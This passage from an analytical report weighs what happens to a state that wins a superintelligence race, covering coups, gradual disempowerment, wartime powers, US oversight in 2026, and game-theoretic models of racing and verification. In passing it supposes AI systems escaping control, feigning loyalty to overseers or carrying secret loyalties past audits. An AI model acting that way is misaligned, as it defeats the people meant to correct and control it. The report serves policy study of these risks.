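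A merger would more clearly concentrate power. It would leave fewer independent experts to expose wrongdoing and bring the project closer to the government. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Forethought concludes that merging is probably harmful on balance, but stresses that this is very uncertain. *AI centralization and the one ring* deliberately argues only against a single project, but it concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

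Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think loss of control is. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many others do. Suppose a merger cuts the risk of losing control by a fifth but raises the risk of a coup from 5 to 10 percent, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The 5 percentage points of added coup risk outweigh the 1.6 points the merger removes for someone who puts the risk of losing control at 8 percent, but not the 8 points it removes for someone who puts that risk at 40 percent.

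Some designs fall between the two. One central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with companies that adapt and sell them. This would give more people access to strong AI, but Forethought has not seen a plan that would reliably stop a central project from ignoring its limits once it became powerful enough. A state that has won a war will often have merged its projects already, so it would have to persuade the people in charge to give up some of their power.

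### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

A determined leader could try to dismantle these protections before seizing power. Forethought accepts this but gives reasons to think the protections would still help. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI supplier without the supplier's agreement, and other powerful people would resist losing their access or their veto. Many potential plotters are opportunists who would attempt a coup only if they had an easy chance. Few leaders can be sure they would be the one to take power, so most have an interest in rules that bind everyone.

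These reasons are more convincing before a contest than after it. A wartime government may own its supplier, and whoever controls the system at victory already knows who could take power. Forethought calls the risk of a coup "alarmingly high" but gives no probability, and it believes early preparation could make the risk very low. Nobody has tested the proposed safeguards against an AI system as capable as the one they are meant to restrain.

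An adviser can still examine a particular state's arrangements by asking how many people would have to help carry out an illegal order from the head of the project, and whether any of them could stop it without using the system. If it would take only two people and neither could stop it, the country's long record of stable government is weak evidence that it will stay stable. Even if an illegal order could be stopped, a leader might gather much of the same power lawfully.

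## Whether the winner's institutions would last without a seizure of power

A state's checks on power can fail while everyone obeys the law. Suppose that ten years after a victory, the legislature still meets, the courts still sit and elections take place on time. But the superintelligent system now drafts the budget, chooses whom the police investigate and writes the summaries that ministers and judges read. Officials may reject its advice, but they rarely do, because it is usually right and they have no independent way to check it.

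Institutions can continue to exist after they stop constraining the people in power. Rome kept its Senate and consuls under Augustus, although he decided who governed. An adviser should therefore ask whether losing an election would still remove the people in charge, and whether a court order would still change what the state does.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, all of which citizens can refuse to do. If AI does the work, the state has less reason to listen to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this could happen even if each AI system does what its user intends, because competition pushes people to rely on AI a little more each year. Kulveit and colleagues add that these losses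 of influence reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it.

In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about five-sixths of American federal revenue, and most of that money came from wages. If that income came from machines instead, the government would have to bargain only with the few companies that owned them, or with nobody if it owned them itself. Strikes would also lose much of their force. A strike by half of all workers halves output if people do all the work, but cuts it by only 2.5 percent if people do 5 percent of the work, unless the strikers do work that machines can't.

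History gives this argument some support. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. But it ended the draft two years later without taking away anyone's vote. Retired people neither work nor fight, yet they do well in most democracies. Rights can therefore outlast the leverage that helped win them, at least while most other citizens still have leverage.

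Oil states offer a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue and need few taxes. Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The evidence suggests that a state's institutions at the time it gets rich matter a great deal, which would be a problem for a winner that suspended many of its own during the contest.

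*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of how the strong treat the weak. It argues that a party able to take everything may restrain itself if it gains from what others will produce later, and that people can protect themselves by moving between rival powers. The paper applies this reasoning to a superintelligence, but the reasoning also fits a government. Neither restraint would protect the winning state's citizens much, because their output would matter less as machines produced more, and victory might have removed the rival they could have moved to.

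Victory could also slow the process down. Foreign rivalry is a strong reason to hand decisions to machines, and a winner with no close rival could keep people in posts that a machine would fill more efficiently. When Kulveit and colleagues' paper appeared on LessWrong, critics replied that citizens with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming and organise against it. That seems right for the early years, but a warning will be of little use once the state no longer needs anything citizens could withhold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, with more and more people employed to supervise AI. They doubt that superintelligence of the kind assumed here will exist, so their forecast has little bearing on a state that has it.

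### Officials who cannot check the system

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney examines how republics limit power. He argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, according to the book's publisher, Princeton University Press. He calls the alternative "negarchy", which the Carnegie Council's review describes as an order in which the parts restrain one another. The American separation of powers is an example.

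Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied these ideas to superintelligence in a 2024 essay, *Bounding Power ∞*. Katzke and Futerman draw on it to argue that superintelligence would confer so much power that it is hard to believe any limits would be effective. If no limits worked, the best a country could hope for might be "enlightened despotism". *AI and Leviathan Part II*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise treats liberal democracy as the by-product of a technological balance that AI will almost certainly change.

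*The Enlightened Absolutists* distinguishes several meanings of "AI dictatorship", including a company too strong to regulate and a government that can predict and control its opponents. It argues that the right tools against them come from constitutional design, a subject that runs from Polybius through Madison to modern political economy. But Madison's tools depend on people in one branch of government being able to understand what people in another are doing.

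In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines that assumption. Theories of government take for granted that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. Rost argues that when the gap becomes very large, separate checks weaken together because they all depend on the same ability to oversee. For example, a court, an auditor and a legislative committee will all approve a bad military budget if none of them can follow the system's reasoning.

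Officials already rely on software they can't check. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* notes that AI now influences decisions in courts, policing and public administration, and that its logic is hard to trace because it is proprietary, too complex, or both. Much simpler software has caused serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by averaging income and sent automated notices to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The calculation had no proper basis in law, but the government used it for about four years before stopping in 2019. A royal commission later established how officials had ignored warnings.

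Robodebt shows that institutions can correct such a mistake, but the correction depended on victims complaining, lawyers suing and some staff objecting. *Liberty by Design* points out that a fully automated department would have no staff to object. The error was also simple enough for a lawyer to explain to a judge, but a superintelligence's error might not be.

### What the atomic bomb changed inside the United States

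The United States has already had to govern itself while a few of its officials controlled a weapon of unprecedented power. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima. The Act moved the atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission and gave the government ownership of the country's bomb material. A joint committee of Congress supervised the commission, and the commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

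The Act also created a new kind of secrecy, under which information about the design of atomic weapons was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. A court could impose the death penalty for the worst breaches. In 1979 the government used this law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

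The president gained the most power from the bomb. A 1948 policy paper, NSC-30, left the decision to use atomic weapons to him, and the president still needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. The defence secretary has no veto, and officers may refuse only an illegal order. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed banning a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war, but Congress has not passed such a law. Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the secrecy and personal control surrounding the bomb spread to the rest of the presidency.

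Much else stayed the same. In June 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no right to seize the country's steel mills, and he returned them the same day. That November, voters elected a president from the other party. Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 while he still had sole authority over a far larger arsenal. Congress also loosened the government's monopoly in 1954 by allowing private companies to own nuclear reactors.

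These episodes are reassuring, but the bomb was little help to Truman, Nixon or Beria at home. It could not run the steel mills, and the state still needed steelworkers, taxpayers and conscripts. A superintelligence could do all their jobs. The history of the bomb is therefore good evidence about secrecy and command, where the changes were large and have lasted, but weak evidence about what happens when citizens lose their leverage.

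### Whether governments give up wartime powers

The United States rejected emergency rule after winning the Revolutionary War. Adam Lebovitz describes in the Journal of American Constitutional History (2025) how Americans experimented during the war with forms of emergency government modelled on the Roman dictatorship. The Constitution left these out, according to Lebovitz, mainly because of a belief that dictatorship was ill-suited to modern government, rather than a fear of concentrated authority. Leaders who thought a superintelligence would make dictatorship work better might reach the opposite conclusion.

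Governments give up much of their wartime size and power after wars. American federal spending rose from about 10 percent of the economy in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, then fell to about 11 percent by 1948. The armed forces shrank from 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Soon after the First World War, Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had made it a crime to abuse the government in print.

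Other wartime powers outlasted their wars. The Espionage Act of 1917 is still in force, and employers still withhold income tax from wages under a system Congress introduced in 1943. Britain kept its wartime identity cards until 1952, and the police found new uses for them. The economic historian Robert Higgs called this a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), because government grows in a crisis and then shrinks only partway back.

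A Senate committee found in 1973 that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency since 1933, and that 470 provisions of federal law gave the executive extraordinary powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. But presidents kept renewing an emergency declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979 for at least 45 years. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it.

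Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This doesn't prove that the emergencies caused the erosion, because countries in trouble are more likely to declare one, and some leaders declare one because they already intend to weaken their opponents.

In these cases, governments seem to give up powers that are expensive or unpopular and keep those that are neither. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers in Manila protested because the army was not sending them home fast enough. A government that used machines instead of soldiers would not face that pressure. A superintelligence that had run the country's surveillance during a war could continue afterwards at little extra cost, and officials could always name a threat it might detect. An expiry date would help, because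 the government would then need a new vote to keep the power. Some surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 lapsed this way in 2020.

### Who can overrule whom in the United States

As of December 2026, American oversight of the leading AI companies depends largely on the companies' promises. On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Signing was voluntary, and the accord appears to have no legal force.

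Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The name can mislead, because Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for any kind of AI. The Force is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the announcement stated no authority for the Force, and that nothing released gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), a Substack post, mentions a charter obtained by Politico that gives the Force 120 days to report on risks, civil liberties and other matters. If that deadline is right, its findings are due early in 2027.

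*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton's appointment puts the country's intelligence chief in charge of domestic AI policy. Intelligence agencies would be among the heaviest users of a superintelligence, so the official who coordinates them is an awkward choice to decide how far others should restrain it.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The task force has asked prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), nothing expressly requires prosecutors to get the task force's approval, but the process will probably slow investigations. The task force also takes over the work of an earlier one that the department set up to challenge state AI laws.

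Those state laws are the main binding rules aimed at the most advanced models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. State laws would have much less effect on a federally owned project, because states generally can't regulate federal operations.

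Developers can also restrict how the government uses their models. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, and it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were mixed. A private company could refuse the government and get a hearing in court, but this check would disappear if the government took over the project during a war.

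| Event | Who could lawfully stop it | What weakens the check |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a model that its auditor thinks unsafe | Congress by passing a law, or a state if the release breaks state law | The accord gives the auditor no clear veto |
| The president puts an AI system in charge of a military task | Congress by law or by refusing money, or a court if someone affected can sue | Secrecy can hide the order, and judges often defer on security |
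| A developer refuses a military use | The president can buy elsewhere or try to compel the company under the Defense Production Act | The company can challenge him in court |
| A state enforces its AI law | Congress by passing an overriding law, or a federal court | The president can't repeal a state law by himself |
| The president orders a nuclear launch | Nobody | Officers may refuse an illegal order |

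Congress has the widest powers in the table, and it may soon use more of them. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats according to early counts in Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. From January they can investigate the companies and refuse to fund programmes they dislike. But overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Democrats would have only 56 and 277 even if they won every seat then undecided.

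All of these powers exist in law, but *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that nobody could enforce them against an official who controlled a superintelligence. The legal arrangements matter most before an official gains that control, while the people who build and run the system still expect to obey them.

### If the winner is an authoritarian state

An authoritarian winner has no free elections to lose, but it could still lose its existing power structure. In China the Communist Party commands the army, and each unit's commander shares authority with a political commissar. The leadership evidently has limited trust in its generals. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and in January 2026 it placed another vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, under investigation.

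Although an AI system has no family to enrich or old comrades to protect, and could report every order a general gave, the Party would also have to trust the engineers who trained it and the officials who held its passwords. The Party has decades of practice at judging officers by their careers, and it can threaten their families and pensions. Neither method works on a system that may only be pretending to be loyal. The Party could put commissars in the laboratory and require two signatures for every change, but this would help only if the commissars understood the changes they were approving.

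The system could also mislead the leadership without being disloyal. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may reinforce an autocrat's mistakes because it learns from data that frightened officials have distorted. A more capable system might detect the lies, but its developers would still have to reward it for telling the leader things he didn't want to hear.

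The Party may be in more danger than its leader. Milan Svolik found that insiders removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. If a system obeyed only the general secretary, he would have much less reason to fear his colleagues or share power with them. The Party could keep its name and congresses but lose its power, as the Roman Senate did under the emperors. He would still grow old, though, and anyone he authorised to take over the system would immediately become a threat to him.

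The Chinese public would probably lose what little influence it has. In late 2022 the government dropped its strict Covid controls within weeks of widespread protests, partly because the controls were hurting the economy. It might have held out longer if machines had kept the factories running.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), an authoritarian system is already built to concentrate power and loses nothing domestically by doing so. This may be true for the ruler, but other members of the elite could lose a great deal. Some of them might therefore prefer an international agreement to a victory that left them at the ruler's mercy.

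### Why the institutions might last

Rich democracies have been durable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell if its income per person was higher than Argentina's in 1975. A winner with a superintelligence could be far richer than that. It could pay every citizen a generous income, and comfortable people have less reason to support a strongman. But those countries' wealth came mostly from citizens' own work, so the finding may not apply to a state that gets its wealth from machines. And Hungary was well above the threshold when its elected government began to weaken the courts and the press after 2010.

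AI could make oversight much better. A legislator today can't read every military contract, but an AI assistant could read them all overnight and list the ones that break the law. It could do the same for a journalist or a citizen with a complaint. This would work only if the overseers get the shared access that Forethought recommends and don't depend on the executive to supply it. Congress could require this before a contest ends and has an obvious interest in doing so.

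Established institutions have also survived great victories. British voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and he left office at once, although his wartime government had held enormous powers over property, work and movement. The United States held a presidential election in 1864, during its civil war. In 1866, but only after the war had ended, the Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open.

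Gradual change also leaves time to respond. A coup may be over in a night, but citizens would probably lose their leverage over years. In that time, voters could still insist on expiry dates for wartime powers and on human staff in the courts and the tax office. But no single year would look like an emergency. Each new task given to the system would save money and probably improve the service, and objectors would have to explain why the state should pay more for slower work.

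## Adding the risks together and comparing them with losing or holding back

An adviser must combine four estimates for the winning state: the chances of a devastating attack from abroad, of losing control of the system, of a coup, and of institutions slowly ceasing to restrain anyone. All four should cover the same period, such as the ten years after the victory. Each should also assume the state has avoided the dangers listed before it. The coup estimate, for example, applies to a state whose system still obeys someone, because plotters can't use a system that no one controls.

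The chance of escaping all four dangers is the product of the chances of escaping each one. If the dangers are a, b, c and d, the total danger is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d).

The next table works through two cases with invented figures.

| Danger in the ten years after victory | Optimistic case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Devastating foreign attack | 2% | 8% |
| Loss of control | 3% | 25% |
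| Coup | 2% | 15% |
| Slow loss of institutions | 5% | 25% |
| The state itself fails (attack or loss of control) | 5% | 31% |
| The state or its form of government fails (any of the four) | 11% | 56% |

Adding the four figures in the cautious case gives 73 percent. That is too high, because a state that has already lost control of its system can't also lose it to plotters.

Entering the contest is much more dangerous than having won it, though people often confuse the two risks. Suppose a racing state has a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war before the contest is decided and even odds of winning if it avoids one, and its leaders would count defeat as failure. In the optimistic case, its chance of an outcome its leaders want is 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.89, or about 38 percent. In the cautious case, it is about 19 percent. Even a government that trusts its engineers and its constitution may therefore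 have good reason not to race.

### Why the estimates move together

Multiplying these figures is valid only if they all describe the same kind of victory. A larger advantage makes foreign attack less likely, but it also makes the system harder to restrain and more useful to whoever commands it. The next example, also invented, compares a modest advantage with an overwhelming one.

| Danger | Modest advantage | Overwhelming advantage |
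|---|---|---|
| Devastating foreign attack | 30% | 2% |
| Loss of control | 5% | 30% |
| Coup or slow loss of institutions | 5% | 20% |
| Total | 37% | 45% |

An adviser who doesn't know how large the advantage will be should work out the total risk for each case separately, then average the two totals according to how likely each case is. At even odds, the answer here is 41 percent. Adding up the lower figure from each row gives only 12 percent, which is far below the danger in either case. Assuming dominance abroad and normal life at home distorts an estimate in this way. Adding up the higher figure from each row gives 61 percent, which is too high.

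Haste raises both the risk of losing control and the risk of a coup, because a hurried project may skip the tests that would reveal a misaligned system and the audits that would reveal a secret loyalty. Better alignment lowers the risk of losing control but may raise the risk of a coup.

### Katzke and Futerman's example

A state also has to compare the winner's danger with the danger of holding back. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival, and thinks loss of control and Chinese dominance are equally bad, will build because 10 percent is less than 20.

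The example leaves out their own warning about concentrated power. Let g be the chance that the United States keeps control of the system but loses its form of government. The danger from building is then

1 − 0.9 × (1 − g).

This exceeds 20 percent when g is above about 11 percent and reaches 23.5 percent when g is 15 percent. On these figures, an American government that valued its constitution as much as its survival would hold back.

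The example also assumes that the contest ends once the United States has built its system. If there were a 10 percent chance that China still finished its own system, with disastrous results, the danger from building would already be 19 percent. A g of just over 1 percent would then be enough to favour holding back.

But these harms may not be equally bad. Many Americans might prefer a home-grown autocracy to foreign domination. If they think it half as bad as foreign domination, g has to reach 22 percent before holding back becomes the better choice.

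Loss of control could also be much worse than Chinese dominance, because it might kill everyone. Suppose China's system would have the same 10 percent chance of escaping as America's. The 20 percent danger from holding back is then a 2 percent chance of losing control and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. Building the American system raises the chance of losing control by eight percentage points and removes the 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. Holding back is better if losing control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance, even if g is zero.

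The answer also depends on who is asking. Brazilians would face a dominant foreign power whichever country won, so they might care mainly that the United States raises the chance of losing control from 2 to 10 percent by building superintelligence. An American official who expected to command the system might not count g as a danger.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

The example treats China's behaviour as fixed, but each government's choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, with these payoffs for each state:

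| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Their printed table lists both states' payoffs in each cell, and it shows a dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first. If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

With the payoffs above, neither state wants to race if the other holds back, and neither wants to hold back if the other races. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better if p is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. (This matches the earlier 11 percent only by coincidence.)

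The threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman treat being left behind as only slightly worse than a mutual race. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, a state would need to be at least 58 percent confident that its rival would also hold back. Someone who feared Chinese dominance above all might well choose a number like that. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is also likely to end in ruin, so the gap between the two outcomes is small. Much of the disagreement about trusting China therefore depends on how bad people think a race would be.

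Advocates of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up their argument as "if we don't build it, then they will", and that the results will be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, although both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Trust would not remove the incentive to race, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

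Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that races are more dangerous and victories less complete than this view assumes. They lower the value of racing alone to 3 and of mutual racing to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their revised numbers, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case therefore also needs two other claims they make, that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

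The combined estimate of the winner's danger can help show which game the states are playing. If a secure victory is worth 12 on Katzke and Futerman's scale, where mutual restraint is worth 10, and any failure is worth 0, then racing while the rival holds back is worth 12 × (1 − danger). This is less than 10 only if the danger is above 17 percent. The optimistic case, at 11 percent, therefore produces a prisoner's dilemma, while the cautious case, at 56 percent, produces a trust dilemma. However, a state whose rival holds back has less need to hurry, so it may face less danger than a state that has won a close contest. This makes a prisoner's dilemma somewhat more likely than the cautious figures suggest.

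### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, Edward Roussel and six co-authors calculate when a self-interested state would pause. The co-authors include Dung and Anthony Aguirre, who have both argued against racing elsewhere. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the front-runner is ahead. It is 0 when the states are level.
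- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if a state does equally well whoever wins safely, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the better-placed state less certain to win.

Each state either races or pauses. Pausing means delaying until the system is fully safe, so a state that pauses may still finish first. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, both sides face a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and his co-authors judged 15 percent to be a reasonable value based on the expert surveys described earlier and an older one in which experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent.

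A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. Four outcomes are possible:

- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", each does whatever it expects the other to do.
- In "Subversion", the front-runner pauses but the laggard races.

The paper's appendix gives the cost at which a state changes its choice. Let r be the 15 percent risk from racing, and L the state's chance of losing if both sides do the same thing. A state will pause if its rival pauses when

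C ≥ (W × L / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ ((1 − r) × W × L / r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) − 1.

The next table applies these formulas to several situations. Unless the table says otherwise, W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Situation | Lowest C at which the state pauses if its rival does | Lowest C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
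| Level, with W at 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level, with σ at 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | Any | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, both will race if C, which measures how much worse losing control is than losing to the rival, is below 1.6. Both will pause if C is above 8.9, and between those values they face a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's example treats loss of control as no worse than foreign dominance, so C is 0 and both states would race. In this model, a moratorium is rational only if leaders think losing control is considerably worse than losing to their rival.

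If one state is ahead by 0.2 and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leading state pauses but the trailing state does not. A leading state therefore can't assume that its restraint will persuade a rival to stop, even when both understand the danger equally well.

The model awkwardly uses r to set both how much speed a state gains by racing and how dangerous racing is. Doubling r to 30 percent lowers the threshold for a mutual pause between level states from 1.6 to 0.6, but raises the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 21.3. If racing were more dangerous without being faster, both thresholds would be lower. The model also assumes that the contest ends when one side succeeds, so the loser's unfinished system poses no danger.

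How high do governments think C is? Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that concern is rising. They cite a 2025 poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban until those conditions are met. Two of the paper's co-authors are affiliated with the institute. Polls of this kind show that voters are worried, but they don't measure how much national power a president would give up to reduce the danger.

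### RAND's version of the game

A RAND model reaches a similar conclusion with fewer variables. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suppose that two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. Reaching AGI first is worth A, and coming second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

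(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Suppose finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2, and x is 20 percent. Acceleration is then worth an extra 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, before counting the danger. If the danger subtracts 1, both countries accelerate. If it subtracts 4, each country prefers to hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 2.4/4, or 60 percent, likely to do the same.

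In RAND's model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate always accelerates too, because the full danger is then unavoidable. In the model of Roussel and his co-authors, the danger depends on the winner's precautions, so a very worried state may pause alone in the hope of winning safely. RAND's assumption fits a contest better if the loser's hurried system could also escape, while Roussel's fits better if the winner can quickly stop its rival's project.

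Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose between normal development and acceleration in each round until AGI arrives. Normal development can then bring steady benefits that acceleration would put at risk. Restraint is easiest to sustain while AGI still seems far away. In the example with a cost of 1, acceleration has a net value of 1.4 in the round in which AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, normal development has to yield only about 0.16 more per round than acceleration for both countries to keep holding back. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield 1.4 more.

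In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) concludes that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

### Leaders may gain where citizens lose

All these models treat a state as a single player, but a leader may value victory differently from the people who would live with its consequences. In Katzke and Futerman's game, a state that races alone gets a payoff of 2, partly because racing alone could end liberal democracy. A president who expected to rule through the superintelligence might value that outcome at 12. He would then face a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance from China would stop him from racing, even if his citizens still preferred mutual restraint.

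Less ambitious leaders may also choose differently than their citizens would. Roussel and his co-authors mention that a governing party facing an election every four years may make short-term choices that harm the country later. A president can announce a breakthrough before the next election, but voters can't see the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

This objection weakens the prediction that states will cooperate, but not the claim that cooperation would be better for their people. It also gives legislatures a reason to insist on a vote before the government starts a crash programme, because most legislators would not control the resulting system and could lose power to those who did.

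### Whether each side could check the other

States that would prefer mutual restraint still need evidence that their rival is holding back. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises could provide it, because no realistic penalty for breaking one would matter much to a state that feared for its survival. They rely instead on verification, which shows each side what the other is doing without changing the payoffs.

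Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because verification thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that help an enemy. In a related paper, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not widespread in the economy and the armed forces.

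Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but they think a superintelligence project would pass. It would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and a government could keep these separate from its military computers. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further evidence.

Detection is one of the weaker parts of Katzke and Futerman's case. The leading AI models are commercial products, and their developers already use them for AI research. A superintelligence might be the next version of such a product, trained in the same data centre, so inspectors might have no separate project to look for. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

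Imperfect verification can still be valuable. Suppose American leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that China is complying with an agreement, and their monitoring would expose a secret project 80 percent of the time. If they find nothing, their confidence should rise to 83 percent, which is above every threshold calculated so far. If they start at only 20 percent, finding nothing should raise their confidence to 56 percent, which is enough for Katzke and Futerman's original payoffs but not for the game in which being left behind is worth −10.

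An agreement also needs a way to respond to cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say enforcement would have to be very strong, and few concrete proposals exist beyond economic sanctions. Katzke and Futerman suggest that fear of war might be enough to deter cheating, but relying on that fear brings back the danger the agreement was meant to remove.

By December 2026, the United States and China had begun to discuss AI but had not agreed to limit it. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover how to test models before release and how to keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US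 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to AI technology. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision made by AI and opposed autonomous AI in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He and Xi were expected to meet again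 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The military pledge would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would need to see how the other side's command systems work. It also would not slow the development of superintelligence. The incident channel is more modest but may be more useful, since each honest report would give the other government some reason to believe the next one.

### If the rival is certain to race

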